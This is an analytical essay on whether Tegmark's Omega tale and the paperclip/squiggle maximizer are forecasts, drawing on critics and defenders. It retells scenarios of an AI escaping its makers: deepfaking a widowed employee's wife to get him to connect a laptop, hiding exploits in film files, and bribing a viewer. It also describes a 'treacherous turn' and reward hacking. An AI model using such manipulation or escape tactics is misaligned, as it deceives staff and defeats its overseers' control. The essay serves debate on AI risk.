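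Tegmark gives up any claim about the date in the footnote, but in the next sentence he predicts that the Omegas' plan "should get even easier to pull off" if the digital economy keeps growing and people can order ever more services online with no questions asked. He would have had no reason to add this if he had meant the tale only as an illustration.

### Darker versions

The tale returns in the fourth chapter, "Intelligence Explosion?". Tegmark first calls films about armed robot uprisings unrealistic and silly. He then says that a takeover would require three steps. People would first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person. They would then use it to create superintelligence, and finally either use the superintelligence to take over the world or let it loose to do so itself. He argues that each step is hard to rule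 out but admits that his arguments for this are "frustratingly vague", so he turns to detailed stories.

Tegmark asks readers to treat the stories skeptically and says they mainly show how clueless people are about what will happen. He starts with the fastest and most dramatic ones because he thinks that people who can't convince themselves such events are extremely unlikely need to understand them well enough to take precautions. He does not present them as "necessarily the most likely".

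This is a sensible way to think about some dangers. A family buys a smoke alarm without expecting a fire, although it does know roughly how often houses burn down. But this reasoning requires much less of the storyteller than of the doubter, who has to show that something is extremely unlikely when nobody has yet built the machine involved.

In the first set of variations, humans stay in control of Prometheus, but the wrong ones. The chief executive may have secretly had goals like Hitler's or Stalin's all along, or power may corrupt him. He could then use Prometheus to read every message, listen to every call and monitor everyone through compulsory bracelets that inject a lethal toxin into anyone who tries to remove them. If he didn't care about winning elections, he could release a slow-acting disease and offer the bracelet as the only cure. Or armed agents might raid the company and take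 Prometheus for their government, possibly while claiming to work for a different one.

In the second set, Prometheus escapes. Tegmark asks you to imagine that a disease has killed everyone over five except you. A group of kindergartners has locked you in a cell and told you to help humanity flourish. They can't read your instructions, and they won't let you out to show them how to plant food. You would probably try to break out, even if you were fond of them, because you could help them much more from outside. Tegmark thinks Prometheus would "probably" try to escape for the same reason, whether or not it had anything like human emotions. This argument is close to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis.

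He then describes several ways Prometheus could escape. In the longest, it targets Steve, a recently widowed Omega on the night shift. It makes a moving, talking likeness of his wife from her videos and posts, and uses it to persuade him to connect her old laptop to the terminal. Nobody has updated the laptop's software since she died, so Prometheus hacks it in seconds. When Steve takes the laptop home to watch a message from the likeness, a hidden program gets into a neighbour's wireless network and from there into computers around the world. Those computers attack the Omegas' system from outside and connect Prometheus to the internet.

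Films are also less safe than the Omegas thought. Prometheus could make a film file with a hidden attack that works only on old media players. Or it could hide a puzzle in the end credits and reward a viewer called Fred with bitcoin for solving it and running the program it leads to. Once free, Prometheus makes the games that the Omegas were afraid to sell and earns $250 million in the first week.

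Tegmark writes that Prometheus would be "highly likely" to escape in the Omega scenario, because even he and the reader can see glaring holes in the security. That makes the prelude awkward to read as a forecast, since he doesn't think its beginning would lead to its ending. If "highly likely" means 80%, the Omegas would stay in control at most one time in five, even if the rest of their plan worked.

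### What the fast start depends on

In all these versions, Prometheus goes from below human level to far above it in days, which is a fast takeoff, and a single power ends up controlling the earth. Tegmark says there is "major controversy" about whether either is likely, with well-known researchers on both sides, and concludes that "we simply don't know yet".

Tegmark explains what would change if the takeoff lasted decades. Other companies would have time to catch up. If several of them had software that could do Mechanical Turk tasks, they would undercut one another until the work paid almost nothing, and the same would happen to the Omegas' other products. The arithmetic of 9% an hour is correct, but it only applies if nobody else has the technology. Tegmark's argument therefore depends on the monopoly, but not on details such as the popcorn and the cartoon.

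The tale also depends on a lot of cheap computing power. If a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its current level (dI/dt = kI), it doubles at regular intervals of (ln 2)/k. Tegmark points out that this growth can't start while people are cheaper than the machine. He imagines a first AGI that costs $1 million per hour of human-level work. The company would keep paying human programmers to improve it. Giving the machine that job would make sense only once its cost fell well below their wages.

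The Omegas have already passed this point by nine on Friday morning. Prometheus does the equivalent of thousands of person-years of work in the time it takes them to drink a Red Bull. Even one thousand person-years, at 2,000 working hours a year, is 2 million hours. That would cost $2 trillion at $1 million an hour, or $2 million at $1 an hour.

Tegmark says the Omegas had made up for poor software with "vast amounts of hardware", so Prometheus could improve a great deal just by writing better software. If each improvement had required new chips, each might have taken months or years. Prometheus also had a copy of much of the web to learn from as soon as it was clever enough. Robin Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, differs from Tegmark in saying that Prometheus manages without vast hardware.

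### What Tegmark claims in his own voice

Near the end of the chapter, under the heading "What Will Actually Happen?", Tegmark writes that "we have no idea" what will happen if people build human-level AGI. He recommends humility because, for every scenario in the chapter, he knows at least one well-respected AI researcher who considers it a real possibility. He also calls the heading a trick question, because people will build AI themselves and so should ask what they want to happen. If aliens were on their way, he argues, it would make sense to wonder what they would do.

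He does commit himself to quite a lot, though. These are the main claims in the third and fourth chapters that bear on the tale:

| Tegmark's claim | How firmly he puts it |
|---|---|
| AI will reach human level and go beyond it | A "non-negligible possibility", with no guarantee that it will ever happen |
| If people build human-level AGI, it will set off an intelligence explosion | "May" |
| If a group controls the explosion, it can take over the world in a matter of years | "May" |
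| If nobody controls it, the AI will take over even faster | "May" |
| A superintelligent Prometheus would try to break out | "Probably" |
| Prometheus would get past the Omegas' security | "Highly likely" |
| Once AGI passes human level, the effort going into improving it will grow rapidly | "Overwhelmingly likely" |
| The takeoff will be fast, and one power will win | "We simply don't know yet" |

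Only the first and last rows make unconditional predictions, and Tegmark is cautious in both. He uses strong wording only in conditional claims, and none of the claims in the table has a date or a numerical probability. He is most confident about what a superintelligent machine would do and how quickly it would improve, and least confident about the speed and the single winner, both of which the Omega tale needs. Nobody could score the table as a forecast that the tale will come true, but a critic could still fairly dispute the conditional claims, since Tegmark plainly believes them.

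### What he has said in interviews

When the book came out, Tegmark gave an interview to the public radio programme Science Friday, *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?* (2017). He said he was less interested in whether to worry, or in trying to "speculate about exactly what's going to happen", than in what people could do now to get a good outcome. When the host asked whether AI would one day be impossible to tell from a person, Tegmark said that leading experts disagreed about whether this would take 30 years or 100, but that the trend was obvious.

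In the book, Tegmark wrote that there was absolutely no guarantee of AGI in our lifetime, or ever. In a later interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin and Harris's *Max Tegmark* (2022), he said he would bet most of his money on AGI, "and a fair bit beyond it, in our lifetime", barring some other catastrophe. The two statements are compatible, but his emphasis had changed.

He also complained that people often confuse the claim that something bad might happen with the claim that it certainly will. He said that believing it might happen, with a reasonable chance of a big impact, is enough to justify safety research. He wanted the work to start early, not "the night before some folks on too much Red Bull switch it on", a description that closely resembles the Omega team.

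Later in the interview he outlined a similar scenario without the fiction. The first company to build AGI might realise that it could take over the world and do whatever its chief executive wanted. If that was illegal, it could capture the government, as he said tobacco and oil companies had done before. He called this "trivial to envision", which is still a claim about what could happen. But he now also expected somebody to build AGI within his lifetime. Together, these statements are closer to a forecast than anything in the prelude.

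But the Omegas' secret lead was starting to look less realistic to Tegmark. He told Wiblin and Harris that powerful AI had turned out to be easy enough to build that "every company and everyone and their uncle" was making one. In March 2023 he organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing giant AI systems, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Six months later he told The Guardian that many company leaders had privately wanted a pause but felt trapped by competition. A comment under Madhav's summary, *The case for halting AI development*, quotes him as saying that "this isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race".

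In the prelude, no other company is close to the Omegas, and nobody suspects there is a race. The competition Tegmark describes in these interviews is more like the slower scenarios in his fourth chapter, where rivals keep one another's profits down and no single company can easily take over. This competition gives less protection against an AI escaping, because companies afraid of falling behind have less time to look for security holes.

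## Yudkowsky's view that the story was misread and hides a different prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks most people who tell the paperclip story get it wrong. In the popular version, somebody tells an AI to make paperclips and it makes far too many. Yudkowsky says he had in mind an AI whose makers wanted something useful but lost control of its goal, so that it ended up wanting tiny objects of no value to anyone else. Bostrom wrote that a paperclip maximizer was possible, but Yudkowsky goes further and expects something about as bad unless people learn to control what a superintelligence wants.

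### Who thought of paperclips first

On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky told the Extropians mailing list, an online group of people who hoped technology would free them from ageing and death, what kind of hostile AI worried him. Of the qualities under discussion, it had only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal seems stupid to people only because of their whole moral make-up.

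Nobody has found an earlier mention of an AI that makes paperclips. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that opened on 28 July 2003, and posted it on his website at about the same time. That was more than four months after Yudkowsky's message, but academics usually submit conference papers months ahead, so Bostrom may have written about paperclips first. His paper cites two of Yudkowsky's works but credits nobody for the paperclips. According to Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, both men belonged to the Extropians and Yudkowsky often corresponded with Bostrom. Either could have got the idea from the other, or they could have thought of it independently.

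Yudkowsky believes the paperclip idea was his. "As far as I know, it's me," he said on Sam Harris's podcast in February 2018. Five years later he offered $200 to anyone who could find an older message he remembered writing, and nobody seems to have claimed the money. One reader had the AI model Claude search the archives of the Extropians list and of SL4, a list Yudkowsky founded, and it found nothing before March 2003. But Claude dated the first paperclip discussion on SL4 to June 2004, and Yudkowsky was discussing paperclips there in February of that year, so the search could have missed other messages too.

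The lost message matters mostly because it might show what the story meant. Yudkowsky remembers writing in it about losing control of an AI's utility function, the rule by which the AI ranks outcomes, so that tiny molecules shaped like paperclips happen to satisfy it most efficiently. In his March 2003 message, he doesn't mention molecules or explain how the AI got its goal. Elsewhere in the thread, he used AIXI-tl, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, as his example of a hostile machine. Hutter defined AIXI-tl to maximise a reward signal, so it is a poor example of a machine that acquires a goal by accident.

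His message of February 2004 is even harder to reconcile with his later account. Keith Henson, another member of the list, had suggested that a paperclip machine might start thinking about what paperclips are for, switch to report covers and eventually give up on paper altogether. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, asked why any of that would matter to a mind that wants only paperclips. Anyone who wants something else, he added, "should not build a paperclip optimization process, of course". That sounds like a machine somebody built to make paperclips. He also guessed that Henson was thinking of neural networks trained by reinforcement, which don't cleanly separate a system's knowledge from its goals. Yudkowsky's imagined machine kept them separate, and its goal never changed. His later worry best fits today's leading AI systems, which are neural networks.

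This doesn't prove that Yudkowsky has misremembered. He could have had a lost goal in mind in 2003 and left it out of a passing remark, but the evidence that he had one in mind comes from what he wrote years later.

### Two ways to get the wrong goal

Yudkowsky complained about the popular version on Twitter on 27 October 2022. When someone replied with the usual reading, he called it "exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and said the lesson people drew from it was "false and not valuable".

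Yudkowsky has also contrasted the meaning he intended with the one he rejects. He meant that the trouble with handing the future to just any superintelligence is that it may most want a world with almost no value, even by the most broad-minded standards. In the reading he rejects, the first general AI might appear in a paperclip factory instead of a research lab, and it does what its owners intended, but to excess.

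The two versions involve different failures. In one, the developers specify the wrong goal. Suppose a company wants an AI to find its way out of a maze in a game. Coins are easy to count, so the company trains the AI by giving it a point for each coin it collects, and the coins reappear after a few seconds. The AI finds a corner with three coins and circles there for the rest of the game. It has learned to do exactly what earned points, but the company gave points for the wrong thing.

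Now suppose the company gives points only for reaching the exit, which is what it wants. In every training maze the exit happens to be a green door. An AI that heads for exits and an AI that heads for anything green will both get full marks, so the company can't tell from the scores which one it has. Then somebody puts the AI in a maze with a green wall, and it walks up to the wall and stays there. The AI learned the wrong goal even though the scoring rewarded the right one.

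Researchers call the job of specifying the right goal "outer alignment" and the job of getting the system to adopt it "inner alignment". The online series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* traces both terms to the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*. People who say the paperclip story was always about inner alignment are therefore using a term that was introduced sixteen years after the story.

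Yudkowsky often compares the learned kind of failure to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more surviving children, but it produced people who like sex and invented contraception. Most people can understand what natural selection favours, but they don't plan their lives around it. In the same way, a superintelligence might know exactly what its makers wanted and not care.

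This helps to explain why he is so hard on the popular version. It implies that people can avoid the danger by wording their orders carefully, which won't help much if training leaves the AI with some other goal. Readers may also dismiss the whole worry as silly because nobody would tell a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as it can.

"False" still seems too strong a word for the popular version. People can give points for the wrong thing, as the company did with the coins, and a reader who concludes that powerful machines need careful instructions has learned something true. One reader defended the popular version on these grounds when Yudkowsky's tweets were discussed.

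The two failures also overlap in Yudkowsky's own writing. He wrote most of the AI entries for Arbital, an explanation website of the mid-2010s, and one of them, *Paperclip maximizer*, lists two central examples of how such a machine could arise. One is an AI that fails to preserve the goal its makers thought they had given it. The other is an AI with "a poorly specified value learning rule". This second AI learns the wrong goal because its makers specified the wrong way of learning, so it is partly a failure of each kind.

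### From paperclips to squiggles

By April 2023, LessWrong's editors had renamed the wiki entry on the paperclip maximizer *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*. According to a historical note in the entry, they did so because many people had thought the story was about an AI told to make paperclips, and had concluded that its lesson was about people failing to give an AI the correct goal. The new name makes that reading less likely because nobody would tell an AI to make squiggles.

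Older wording on the Alignment Forum, a sister site, shows that the editors also changed the entry's account of where the idea came from. They originally wrote that Bostrom first described the paperclip maximizer in 2003, then that it came up in conversations between him and Yudkowsky, and finally that Yudkowsky mentioned it first, on the Extropians list. The historical note at first stated as fact that inner alignment was "the originally intended lesson". An editor later worded this more carefully, writing that Yudkowsky "has since stated" it.

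The entry was only partly rewritten. The current version still describes a squiggle maximizer that improves its own intelligence to make more paperclips and turns the earth into "paperclip manufacturing facilities", a phrase from Bostrom's paper.

Some readers objected to the new name. One argued that an AI that makes ordinary paperclips because somebody asked for them is not a kind of squiggle maximizer, so the editors had replaced one idea with another. He wrote that even if both grew out of the same remark, that is only etymology. Another reader thought the paperclip story was good for teaching beginners, even though nobody believes it will happen exactly like that. To this reader, squiggles looked like a theory of what an AI would really do after killing everyone, and he or she wanted to know where anyone had argued for it.

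### What Yudkowsky predicts

The reader was right that the squiggle story includes a prediction. In a 2021 debate with Paul Christiano about how suddenly AI would change the economy, Yudkowsky said his "mainline view", roughly what he thought most likely, was that the economy would keep growing at 5% a year until everybody fell over dead within three seconds and "the world gets transformed into paperclips". He was using paperclips to stand for an outcome he expected, not to mean literal paperclips.

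His argument for squiggles starts from how a goal might add up. On Yudkowsky's definition in the Arbital entry, a paperclip maximizer's score is the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts:

U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

Here t₁ is the lifetime of the first paperclip, and so on up to the last. Ten paperclips that each last 100 seconds give a total score of 1,000, the same as one paperclip that lasts 1,000 seconds. A paperclip's size doesn't affect the score. A gram of iron makes about one ordinary paperclip, but it contains roughly 10²² atoms. If a string of a hundred atoms in the right shape still counts as a paperclip, the same gram makes about 10²⁰ of them. The machine would therefore make its paperclips as small as it could.

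In a 2024 discussion, Yudkowsky argued that a very wide range of goals would be best served by making things small, because each object counts once and smaller objects leave material for more. He compared this to buying cookies for a dollar rather than a hundred thousand dollars. He counted the small size of the squiggles as part of "the prediction" and thought it more likely than chance, but he said his conclusions don't depend on it. His argument does depend on the result being worthless, and he said that nickel squiggles the size of a solar system would be no better. The goals might even turn out to be far more complicated than human ones.

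When asked for a number, Yudkowsky guessed that one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles, though he said he had never considered the question before that day. He added that the guess didn't sound wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude either way. One in four is odds of 1 to 3, and multiplying or dividing those odds by a hundred gives a range from about 0.3% to about 97%, so almost any result would fit. He gave no number for the part of the prediction that his argument depends on.

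That part is still a real prediction, but it applies only to a superintelligence that nobody controls, and if he is right, nobody will be left to confirm it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, and its title sums up a common complaint about his arguments.

The complaint is fairer to some parts of his view than to others. People can already check whether AI systems pick up goals their makers never rewarded. If training kept producing the intended goal as systems grew more capable, that ought to make Yudkowsky's prediction less likely. He could reply that an AI with the wrong goal may behave perfectly until its situation changes, like the one that looked for green doors. But if he explained away every good result this way, no evidence could count against his view.

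### How the story changed as people retold it

In 2012 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told the story on his blog and credited it to Yudkowsky. He described an AI "whose programming would cause it" to turn as much matter as possible into paperclips. His wording fits either version, since a programmer might have meant the machine to make paperclips or made a mistake.

That room had disappeared by September 2014, when Angela Chen wrote about Bostrom for the Chronicle of Higher Education in the article that CSER reposted. She asked readers to imagine a machine "programmed with the seemingly harmless" goal of getting paperclips. Her machine begins by collecting paperclips, which no machine does in Bostrom's 2003 paper. The older LessWrong entry has an AI whose goal is to enlarge its paperclip collection, so Chen's detail may have come from there.

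A year later, The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk’s fear of the robot uprising* told the story with business owners, who programme an AI to make paperclips when they really want a few factories and more profit from their "paperclip venture". The article treats this as perverse instantiation, but Bostrom's book had put paperclips under infrastructure profusion, where the trouble is that the AI never stops building. The mistake is small, but it moves the story further towards one about an AI taking a bad order literally.

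In the 2017 computer game *Paperclips*, the goal comes from a human player. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* describes how the player starts by repeatedly pressing a button marked "Make Paperclip" and finishes by converting the universe into paperclips.

Ough's book merges two versions of the story. He writes that Bostrom imagined an AI with the task of improving a paperclip factory's output, then quotes Bostrom's sentence about transforming "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" to describe what follows. That sentence is from Bostrom's 2003 paper, where factories appear only at the end, as what the earth turns into. The factory at the start is from Bostrom's 2014 book. Bostrom put this chapter on his own website, so either he didn't notice the mix-up or it didn't bother him.

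The new name doesn't seem to have reached the wider public. TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026) still describes "an AI system given a single goal", to maximise the number of paperclips in the world, and credits the thought experiment to Bostrom in 2003.

### Whether it was a misreading

People who tell the factory version are reading Bostrom correctly. His 2014 book describes a factory AI with the paperclip goal, and far more people have read that book than an old mailing list. His 2003 paper is less clear because he blames a mistake by the programmers, who could have written down a bad goal or chosen a bad way for the machine to learn one. Yudkowsky's version could fit the 2003 paper, but it doesn't easily fit the factory story.

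Yudkowsky's complaint makes most sense as a claim about his own story. People have credited him with a lesson he didn't intend, or have used his example to teach someone else's. He has reason to be annoyed, but that doesn't make Bostrom's version a mistake.

The complaint most surprised readers who already took AI risk seriously. One said it made him question his own sanity, because the version Yudkowsky rejected was "used pretty much everywhere". He cited Bostrom's book, Rob Miles's videos about an AI that collects stamps, and the introduction to AI risk on the blog Wait But Why, all of which were serious attempts to explain the danger.

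Another reader asked why Yudkowsky had let nearly everyone misunderstand a famous example for a decade and then corrected it with an unclear tweet. This is a little unfair, because he had already complained in the Arbital entry that the popular press "sometimes distorted" the idea into a story about a paperclip factory, and he had explained his meaning in a tweet in December 2018. But he had also passed up chances to correct the misreading. Econlib (2016) printed a list of his main claims with replies, in which he used the paperclip maximizer to show that an AI needn't hate you to hurt you, since "you're made out of atoms" it could use. He didn't say where the AI's goal had come from, and his point didn't require it, but a reader who already pictured a factory would have found nothing there to correct that.

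Another writer blamed the misreading on repeated use of the same example. People can compare several examples of an idea and work out what they have in common. With only the paperclip example, they couldn't tell whether the person giving the order was part of the point.

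## The critics' view that the stories are forecasts, and bad ones

Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, wrote that these arguments had led people to give millions of dollars and change careers. This is the best reason to treat stories like Bostrom's and Tegmark's as forecasts, whatever their authors called them. People rarely change careers over something they think is merely possible. If the paperclip maximizer helped persuade someone to change careers, she probably came to think something like it was fairly likely, and critics can ask whether she was right.

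Defenders can answer that the arguments around the stories persuaded people, and that the stories only made those arguments easier to remember. So most of the critics dispute the arguments as well.

### What the Omega tale takes for granted

Tegmark introduced *Life 3.0* as a book about life that can design its own hardware. In his review on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson writes that Tegmark says little about this, and that the book is mainly about a future in which AI systems quickly redesign their own software. Prometheus, the Omega Team's AI, does this, so Hanson treats the story as part of Tegmark's main thesis.

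He finds that it assumes there is a simple, general, undiscovered method for making a computer more intelligent overall without first making it good at most particular tasks. It also assumes that the computer, once intelligent, can learn almost any task from modest amounts of data and hardware. Finally, it assumes that one small team finds the method and keeps it secret, and that no other team is close behind.

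Hanson points out that people don't learn this way. If they did, children would spend their early years becoming clever in general and then pick up whatever skills they needed. Instead, students mostly learn particular skills and struggle to apply what they heard in a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. The closest precedent he can think of is when humans first became able to talk, reason and copy one another, and they still took roughly a million years to take over.

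Hanson expected a 350-page book to argue for all this in detail, but he found mostly suspicions, and he calls himself "underwhelmed". Tegmark suspects that a thinking machine could be simpler than the human brain, because evolution had to make brains that could assemble and repair themselves. He doubts that several superintelligences could coexist for long, since whoever thought theirs was the strongest might strike first. He also argues that a team whose AI improved fast enough could stay ahead of everyone else. Hanson agrees, but says this is little help in judging how likely any team is to find such a fast way to improve.

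Tegmark's best defence is that he never said the tale was likely. He wrote that "we simply don't know yet" whether the takeoff would be fast or whether one power would win, and he discussed slower scenarios in the same chapter. Hanson also makes him sound more certain than he was by leaving out a condition. Hanson sums up Tegmark as believing that "we probably face extinction" unless people quickly solve ethics, computer security and much else. In the passage Hanson quotes, Tegmark says that if people cede control to a superintelligence before they have answered such questions, its own answer "is unlikely to involve us".

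This defence is weaker when applied to Tegmark's call for people to work on safety before anything goes wrong. Hanson doubts that technology in general needs more of this work, and he thinks too much precaution has arguably killed nuclear power. To show that AI is an exception, Tegmark needs a better reason than "we don't know" to think that a sudden takeover is more than barely possible.

Later events partly support Tegmark and partly support Hanson. In *Varieties of Doom*, a LessWrong essay from November 2025, the blogger JDP describes the transformer, a general design for neural networks published in 2017, as a "simple spell" for summoning a ghost into the machine. That sounds a little like the simple, general method that Hanson doubted. But JDP also says that progress in AI has depended more on capital than on brilliance, so he no longer expects a small team to win with a secret machine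 in a basement. Language models built on transformers also needed enormous amounts of data and hardware. They gained general ability by learning a great many particular things, which is closer to Hanson's picture of how students learn.

### How "possible" turns into "probable"

Ben Goertzel builds AI systems and organised a conference with Bostrom in 2012. He expected human-level AI within one or two decades, sooner than most of the experts Bostrom cited. *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), his review of Bostrom's book, accepts much of Bostrom's picture of the future but objects to how Bostrom gets from showing that something could happen to concluding that we should expect it.

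Goertzel reduces the argument to three steps, which he calls the Scary Idea:

1. There are many possible minds far more powerful than ours that would be indifferent to us.
2. It is possible, or highly probable, that the powerful AIs people build will be indifferent to us.
3. Powerful AIs that are indifferent to us will probably do things that are bad for us.

Goertzel finds the first claim hard to dispute. He thinks nobody can know about the third, since very advanced machines might go off somewhere and leave people alone. The second is the core of the argument, and he gives it in two versions, one saying "possible" and the other "highly probable". He included the stronger version because he had often heard people at Yudkowsky's institute argue for it, though he thought they had good grounds only for the weaker one. They liked to say that a mind picked at random from all possible minds almost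 surely wouldn't care about humans, and Goertzel replies that a mind people have engineered and taught is not random.

Goertzel makes fun of the orthogonality thesis for the same reason. Bostrom says that almost any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with almost any goal. Goertzel answers that the laws of thermodynamics also allow, in principle, your head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao, but nobody spends much time worrying about that.

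The instrumental convergence thesis is closer to a prediction, but Goertzel complains that Bostrom words it too loosely to test. Bostrom writes that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents would likely pursue goals such as acquiring resources. Goertzel asks whether this means 90% of them, 10% or 0.01%, and says nobody knows enough to give even a rough number. He thinks Bostrom typically avoids saying anything that could be "definitively proved wrong" while still making his beliefs very clear.

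Goertzel's evidence for this is mostly Bostrom's tone. Bostrom called a chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" and wrote no matching chapter about utopia. He also wrote that in a fast takeoff, nobody would notice anything unusual "before the game is already lost". Goertzel objects that Bostrom assumes a bad result by choosing these words, when a fast takeoff might just as well produce a friendly machine. But in the next sentence Bostrom says that humanity's fate would depend on preparations made beforehand, so he does allow for a good result.

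Bostrom has a fairly strong reply. Goertzel admits that Bostrom never states in his book that AIs built in the ordinary way would probably kill everyone. Bostrom's argument doesn't need that claim, because even a small chance of extinction would justify the work he recommends. And if the risk can't be quantified, nobody can be confident that it is low. Goertzel is right that uncertainty doesn't justify a high probability, but it doesn't justify dismissing the danger as far-fetched either.

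Ben Garfinkel made a similar objection in an interview with Lempel and colleagues, published when he was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Garfinkel had found the classic arguments convincing at first. When he re-examined them, he thought they often relied on vague concepts and toy thought experiments, and he doubted that these were strong evidence about real machines.

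Garfinkel objects in particular to predicting a technology by counting the possible ways to build it. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane, he says, leave at least one window open. If a small plane has ten windows that can each be open or shut, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and all but one have an open window. A combination picked at random would have a 99.9% chance of including an open window. But the people who build planes want the windows shut, so we can learn almost nothing about real planes from the count.

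Garfinkel applies the same reasoning to goals. There are far more ways to scatter the atoms in a room than to keep the furniture whole, so most possible preferences about how to arrange those atoms would involve tearing everything apart. He has no such preference himself, which is unsurprising given how people acquire their preferences. He concludes that the fraction of possible AIs that would be dangerous matters less than whether the process that makes them tends to select safe ones.

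The comparison is limited because an engineer can see an open window, but a company can't easily see whether its maze-running AI has learned to look for exits or for green doors. The aeroplane example shows that a bad outcome doesn't follow from counting possible minds, but not that training will produce good minds. Garfinkel says only that the process "maybe" outweighs the count.

He also doubted the sudden jump in ability in many of the stories. If AI systems improve gradually and companies use them widely, he argued, people should see smaller failures before catastrophic ones. The malicious code in Christiano's Toronto example was a failure of that kind. It supports Garfinkel's view that there would be warnings, though it is also evidence that the warnings are about something real, which Garfinkel never doubted. He wanted the field of AI safety to keep growing, but he was uncomfortable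 with how much money and how many careers depended on arguments that so few sceptics had examined closely.

### Too clever to be so stupid

Steven Pinker is more dismissive of the stories. In a passage reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he considers a system that pursues one goal, such as making paperclips, and is oblivious to every other, such as not turning people into paperclips. He calls such a system "artificially stupid" and says that no technologically advanced society would build one and put it in charge of anything.

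Pinker takes the paperclip story as a forecast. In *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science, he lists AI "that will turn us into raw materials" among modern doomsday fears, along with nanobots that engulf us and Bulgarian teenagers who brew a genocidal virus.

Pinker's remark about stupidity doesn't fit the machine Bostrom described, which can understand people's wishes without sharing them, just as a burglar understands that the householder wants to keep the television. People on LessWrong had already made this reply to Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher with an objection much like Pinker's. A contributor to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* explained that Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has the goal of making people happy and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. The AI understands their protests, but the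 protests don't change what it does.

A machine that outwitted everybody would be just as dangerous even if Pinker reserved the word "intelligent" for machines that balance many goals sensibly.

In *A detailed critique of one section*, the writer Émile Torres accused Pinker of misrepresenting ideas and ignoring contrary evidence in the chapter of *Enlightenment Now* on existential threats. Pinker had listed Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, among the experts who don't fear an AI catastrophe. Torres objected that Russell does worry about badly designed AI, including a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Pinker (2019) replied in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* that Russell says in the same article that "there are reasons for optimism" and lists five ways in which people will manage the risks.

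Torres and Pinker can both be right about what Russell wrote. Pinker reads the paperclip story as a prediction of disaster, so he counts Russell's optimism as disagreement with it. But if the story claims only that a badly designed AI would be a disaster, Russell can accept it and still expect people to design AI well.

Pinker's claim that no advanced society would build such a machine and give it power is itself a forecast. The usual answer is that a society could do so without meaning to. The designers may choose a goal that seems harmless because they haven't thought through what it would lead to. Bostrom also describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to win. A sensible society might give such an AI power because it had passed every test.

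Goertzel sees no way to rule this out, but also no reason to think it especially likely. He suggests that researchers could learn more by experimenting with AI systems less capable than people, to see when they turn against their makers and whether a closer relationship with those makers makes a difference.

### What language models did to the argument

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, describes a device that grants wishes. You ask it to get your mother out of a burning building, but you forget to say that she should be alive and unhurt. Yudkowsky argued that human wishes have so many unstated parts that it is very hard to ask for what you really want.

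OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in 2023. If you asked it how to rescue your mother, it assumed you wanted her alive. Some people concluded that Yudkowsky had made a prediction and got it wrong. He and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied that they had always expected AI to understand what people want, and that the hard part was getting it to care.

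Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought this reply left something out. A babysitter may know what parents want for their children, may be able to tell them truthfully, whenever they ask, whether a plan fits what they want, and may want to carry out their wishes herself. Barnett agreed that MIRI had never doubted that AI would know what people want, and that GPT-4 might not care. But he argued that MIRI had expected trouble getting usable answers from AI, because it thought people would struggle to produce an explicit function that rates outcomes roughly as a person would. He believed GPT-4 was well on the way to being such a function.

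Barnett supported this by quoting MIRI. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, Soares told the story from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He said the story was "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at a task like filling a cauldron. He also offered to consider bets on whether they would soon tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do.

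Yudkowsky answered that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. Barnett replied that he had never claimed Yudkowsky thought so, and asked readers to compare Yudkowsky's comment with the post. Yudkowsky made the more useful point that an AI can predict what people want without wanting it too. He argued that the complexity of human wishes still matters, because a complicated thing is harder to get into a machine's preferences than a simple one.

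Others in the discussion under Barnett's post tried to work out what GPT-4 had changed. One suggested that a programmer no longer has to write out human values, because a short line of code can make the AI query GPT about what is good. Somebody objected that dialing a random phone number and asking whoever answers takes just as little code, and nobody thinks that would make a superintelligence safe. Defenders of Barnett replied that a stranger on the phone would be slow and wouldn't know the situation, while a language model could be part of the AI and evaluate every step. That is an advantage, but the AI would still have to act on the answers.

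How much Barnett's evidence counts depends on what MIRI should have expected. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to align. Before seeing GPT-4, she would have given a 90% chance that a model like it would do what people mean if alignment is easy, and a 50% chance if alignment is hard. After she sees that GPT-4 does so, her probability that alignment is easy should rise from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. But if she would have said 90% in both cases, it should stay at 50%.

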